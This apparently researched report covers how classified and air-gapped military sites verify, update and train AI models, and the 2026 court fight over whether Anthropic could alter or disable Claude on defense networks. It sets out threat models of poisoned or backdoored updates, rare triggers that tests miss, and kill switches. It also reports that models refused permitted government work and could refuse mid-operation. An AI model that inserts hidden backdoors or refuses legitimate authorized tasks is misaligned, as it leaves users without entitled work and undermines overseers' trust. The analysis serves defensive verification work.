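An air-gapped site can check a receipt from a public log, but it can't see what the log's operator added later. It also can't compare roots with other readers, so an operator could prepare a split view for this site. The intake team's check against the witnesses' signatures is the best defense. The team should download the release under an ordinary account so the operator doesn't know which copy is going to a military site.

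An air-gapped site can't use NVIDIA's online service for checking GPU attestation reports, so it needs a local verifier. The intake team has to bring in the chip makers' certificates, the expected values for firmware and drivers, and lists of keys the makers no longer trust.

AMD's processors complicate the timing because each chip signs its reports with a different key after a firmware update. If the headquarters has eight servers with two processors each, it needs 16 new certificates before it can check those reports again. The intake team should bring these in with the firmware. Requesting them one after another could reveal to AMD which chips belong to the same customer, so some sites may prefer to obtain them in a larger batch.

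Guards and locked rooms make physical attacks on the processors much less likely at a headquarters than in a commercial data center, unless the attacker works there. But an enemy who captures a field device has weeks to carry out an attack such as TEE.fail. The unit should remove a lost device's keys from its list immediately. Devices that are out of contact won't receive the removal until they next connect, so they should not accept updates from each other.

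### Faults that the supplier never hears about

Suppose an analyst finds that release 15 sometimes drops the word "no", so that a report of no troops near a bridge becomes a report of troops. The supplier needs the original document to reproduce the fault, but the document is secret. Anthropic's engineers had at least limited access to conversations when they investigated their 2025 faults, but a supplier to a classified site may have none.

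When a model makes a mistake on a classified text, the site can try to write an unclassified text that causes the same mistake, have a reviewer clear it, and send it to the supplier. This works if the fault depends on the text's grammar or length. If it depends on the subject matter, only supplier staff with the right clearance can investigate, and they have to do so on site.

Isolated sites also don't learn about faults found at other sites. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 requests, staff at a headquarters that handles 4,000 requests a day would see it about every 25 days and may dismiss it as a fluke. Across ten such sites, it would occur about every two and a half days. Sites on the same classified network could share one incident log and record the release's digests with each fault. A fully air-gapped site would have to send its reports by courier.

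Incidents at commercial customers can fill some of the gap as long as the military runs the same version they do, but it may not. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes contract papers in which the Defense Department sought a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this language and that the signed contract doesn't include it. Public tests of the ordinary model would be poor evidence of how such a version responds to dangerous requests.

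The dispute over those papers is a version-control failure. On 6 February, both sides signed a document recording their agreement to version "P00003" of the contract. The Intercept, which published Biddle's article, received a text with that label through a freedom of information request for final contracts only. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then hours later said to disregard the confirmation. If the signed document had included the digest of the contract file, anyone with both could have quickly checked whether the text was the version agreed to.

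### Models trained on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data. Models on classified networks could already read such data to answer questions, but their weights didn't change. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a model would be trained in an accredited data center. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. The Pentagon planned to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to test how well the models performed.

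The report relied on an unnamed defense official. No later public account appears to establish whether the training has begun. The department describes ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, as tailored to military users, but it handles unclassified work and is not evidence of classified training.

Training of this kind would produce a new artifact that the original supplier never signed. How much of the supplier's evidence survives depends on the method:

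| | Training all the weights | Training an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's signature | No longer matches the weight files | Still matches the base model |
| What the site has to sign | The whole model | The adapter, and its pairing with the base model |
| After a supplier update | Repeat the training on the new weights | Train a new adapter for the new base model |
| Returning to the supplier's version | Load a stored copy of the original | Remove the adapter |

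An adapter is easier to control, since a verifier can check the base model against the supplier's key and the adapter against the site's key. It still needs full testing, because a small file can greatly change the model's behavior. In both cases the site has to write the build record itself, including the base model's digest and a commitment to the training data that incorporates secret random values.

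Signatures can't stop a model from revealing secrets it learned in training. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warns that a model could reveal an agent's name, for example, to military users without the necessary clearance, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek summary of the same report. Software that retrieves files from a document index can check each user's clearance first, but nobody can reliably do this for facts that training has spread across a model's billions of weights. The safest rule is to classify the model at the level of the most sensitive file it learned from. If it learned from two restricted programs, only people cleared for both should use it.

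Testers can check for leaks by planting random strings in the training data and then trying to make the model repeat them. If the model repeats them, the site should restrict access further or retrain without the sensitive files. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the model won't leak real data, because a name that appears in 50 reports is easier to memorize than a random string that appears once.

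Local training also makes updates slower. If the supplier publishes a release every two months, and the site needs six weeks to retrain its adapter and test the result, the site will run the latest release for only about two weeks before the next one comes out. It will probably skip some releases and keep running an older base model with known flaws. The supplier can't help much, because it can't repeat the training without the data and may never be allowed to see the finished model.

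## The court record on who could alter Claude in military systems

In March 2026 a senior Defense Department official warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter its model Claude during a military operation. Anthropic sued, and the litigation put statements on the public record about who delivers, tests and can change a model on military networks. Suppliers and agencies seldom publish such details.

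### How the dispute reached two courts

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in fall 2025 to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

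On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to label the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it. The department issued two formal designations on 3 March, each under a different statute. Anthropic challenged one in a federal trial court in San Francisco and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington.

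### The department's fears

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, made the technical case in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation if it believed the military had crossed one of its "redlines". He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and of hidden biases or backdoors in a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

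Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later explained that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them for permission before making an exception to a redline. Waiting for permission could delay a commander, but the delay would come from the contract, so no control over software updates would remove it.

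The department's argument changed within weeks. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his declaration of 24 March, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. The department's lawyers later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now described the threat as a poisoned update, which Anthropic would secretly alter before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy judgments.

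This argument is technically much stronger because it doesn't require any connection to the military network. The supplier could make the harmful changes during training, and the department itself would then install the altered model.

Restrictions that aren't secret can also cause trouble. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and because these refusals come from the weights, a customer has no separate rule to delete. The department's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The court saw no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence, and it didn't establish whether the refusals came from the model's training or from a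 filter around it. The incident still shows that government staff can run into limits designed for other customers if they use a version not tailored to their work.

### Anthropic's account of a static model

Anthropic answered that it hands over a finished model and has no control over it afterwards. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, described the process in a declaration:

1. Anthropic trains a new model and provides it to the department or to a main contractor.
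2. The department and outside cloud companies test the model's security and evaluate its behavior. They use prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the results with model baselines and human responses.
3. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback but doesn't run or supervise the evaluation.
4. If the model passes, the department approves it for operational use, and it replaces the old model completely.

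According to Ramasamy, Anthropic can't patch a deployed model the way a company patches ordinary software. Once a model is in service, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down, and the model doesn't change on its own.

Anthropic can also see very little of how the military uses Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited safeguard that records risk scores for prompts but can't block a request or affect the model's behavior. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. It therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two redlines, which were promises in a contract.

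This account comes from Anthropic's executives, and the court cited no independent inspection of the networks. However, the department and its contractors were well placed to find any hidden connection. The department described an audit of Anthropic's existing products for malicious or unintended software, and did not claim in court that the audit had found any. In its arguments, it also relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing. The account is therefore fairly strong evidence, although network traffic records or hardware attestation reports would be stronger.

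The claim that a deployed model is static is true of its weights. Its answers can still change, as Anthropic's faults of August 2025 showed, because engineers can change the software that runs the weights. On military systems, those engineers would work for the cloud company, the main contractor or the department. The lawsuits concerned Anthropic's ability to alter Claude, so they produced much less evidence about these engineers, who were in a better position to alter it.

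### The ruling in San Francisco

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. Section 3252, the statute at issue, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms.

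The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic lacked access to its models after deployment. In the legal sense used here, "undisputed" means that Anthropic submitted evidence and the government offered nothing to contradict it, so the court didn't have to choose between conflicting technical accounts.

Lin wrote that the risk of poisoned updates posed no emergency, because the department tests each Claude model before using it and decides when to install the next one. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that many suppliers of military software could try to slip an unwanted function into an update.

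The government could have argued more strongly that testing has limits, but it submitted no evidence that its tests would miss a vulnerability. Published research provides some evidence that they could, since Su and colleagues' proof that ordinary tests can miss a rare trigger would apply equally to altered weights. But tests of every other supplier's models have the same weakness, so it would not have justified singling out Anthropic.

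### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. According to *Case*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the proceedings, the majority found that balancing the risks of new technology was the defense secretary's responsibility. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao had signaled this view at the hearing in May, when they questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth.

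The majority concentrated on what Anthropic does before delivery. In passages quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model performing functions the department considered authorized and necessary. The majority noted Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it objects to. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but said the definition of a supply chain risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

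The majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. A model that refuses a task halfway through could have this effect. But a refusal that comes from training needs a different remedy from the remote shutdown in Michael's memo. Better network security would prevent the shutdown but not the refusal.

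Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she argued that the government can't use this law to blacklist a company for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic *did* fit the definition, but this must be a mistake, since it would put her on the majority's side.) Being open about restrictions matters in practice because it lets a customer test for them, plan around them or buy another model. Otherwise, the customer may discover them during an operation.

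| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Main technical point | Anthropic can't reach a deployed model | Anthropic can shape a model before delivery |
| Whether the supplier must have a bad motive | Yes, the law concerns adversaries and covert sabotage | No, a reasonable fear of what the supplier might do is enough |

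Both technical points can be true, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the San Francisco case. Neither ruling is evidence that anyone tampered with Claude. Lin found that the government had identified no basis for believing that Anthropic had tried to interfere with military operations, and the majority needed only a reasonable fear that it might. It is also unclear which military tasks, if any, Claude Gov refuses. Lin wrote only that Claude Gov has some of the commercial model's protections.

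On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

### Removing Claude

The department began replacing Claude long before either ruling. On 5 March its chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems and networks. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March but did not require the department to keep using Claude. On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Its September ruling lets the department finish replacing Claude and bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but it does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

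Finding every use of a model is harder than switching off a chatbot. Contractors had built Claude into products for the government and used it to create other products. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members had no clear guidance on work done with help from Anthropic's tools. A bill of materials could list a model that runs inside a product, and administrators could use digests to search their disks for copies of the weights, but neither would show which lines of code Claude had helped write.

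### What a signed update chain could have settled

In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic argued that Hegseth had failed to consider less intrusive measures, including "operational controls". A signed update chain would be one such control. The department's servers could have loaded only models signed by both Anthropic and the department, as in the example of the air-gapped headquarters, and recorded the digests of everything they loaded.

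Michael's original claim would then have been easy to test. Staff could have computed the digests of the weights in use and compared them with the approved ones. If Claude had suddenly stopped working or begun refusing requests, the records would also have helped to find out why:

| Cause | What investigators would find |
|---|---|
| Someone replaced the weights | The weights have a new digest |
| Someone edited the system prompt or a filter | The weights match, but the prompt or filter doesn't |
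| The model's training makes it refuse | Everything matches, and a stored copy also tends to refuse |
| A server failed, or someone cut off the service | Everything matches, and a stored copy works normally |

Signatures would narrow the search for whoever replaced the weights. If the new files had no valid signature from Anthropic, suspicion would fall on an intruder or on someone at the department, the contractor or the cloud company. If they had a valid signature, someone used Anthropic's key, possibly after stealing it. If the department had signed them too, investigators would need to ask who approved them.

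These records would show whether a change had occurred, but not whether Anthropic was able to make one, because a backdoor that nobody had used would leave no trace in the ledger. To rule out a backdoor, engineers would have to inspect the network connections and the software that runs the model. Hardware attestation could then help confirm that the servers were running the software they had inspected. Besides creating a record, requiring the department's signature stops the servers from loading a model that the department hasn't approved.

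A badly designed update chain could create the kill switch that Michael feared. If the servers stopped whenever Anthropic's metadata expired, the company could shut them down by not signing a new timestamp. If they automatically applied Anthropic's withdrawal notices, a single notice would be enough. The department should therefore sign its own timestamps and have a person decide how to respond to each withdrawal notice. An official could then keep a flawed model running during an emergency, but might sometimes keep it running too long.

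### Training, future versions and trust

A poisoned update from Anthropic would have a valid signature, so the update chain would deliver it like any other release. The signature would help only after someone discovered the poison, when it would be strong evidence that the altered weights came from Anthropic and not from a contractor. The ledger would record which servers had loaded them. Having to sign the update would therefore deter a company from sabotage somewhat. But the signature wouldn't show whether the company had poisoned the model deliberately or trained it on data that someone else had poisoned.

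A signed build record would help hold Anthropic to its account of how it trained the model, but that account would still come from Anthropic.

For restrictions that a supplier admits to, direct testing is more useful than a record of the training. The department could give Claude Gov a random sample of tasks the contract permits, count the refusals, and sign the results together with the model's digest. If the model refused none of 300 tasks, the department could be about 95% confident that the model would refuse fewer than 1% of similar ones. Such a test would have given both courts a measured refusal rate to consider. The test wouldn't rule out a refusal that depends on a rare trigger, and testers might not think to include the unusual tasks that come up in a war.

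The result would also apply only to the version tested. Each new Claude model replaces the old one completely, so it might refuse tasks that its predecessor accepted. If it did, the department could reject it and keep the old model for as long as its contracts and hosting arrangements allowed. A supplier's lasting power over such a customer comes mostly from withholding things, such as a better model or a fix for a known flaw, and cryptographic signatures cannot force the supplier to provide them.

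Lin held that the government could not treat a company as a potential saboteur because it was stubborn or critical. The Washington majority thought the department's fear about Claude's design was reasonable. Neither ruling depended on whether the files on the department's servers matched the ones it had tested. Better records could have settled the kill-switch claim in March, but the parties would still have disagreed about whether to trust Anthropic's next model. Replacing Claude doesn't remove the risk of a poisoned update, because the new suppliers also deliver weights that nobody can read. The department therefore needs the same tests and records for each of them.
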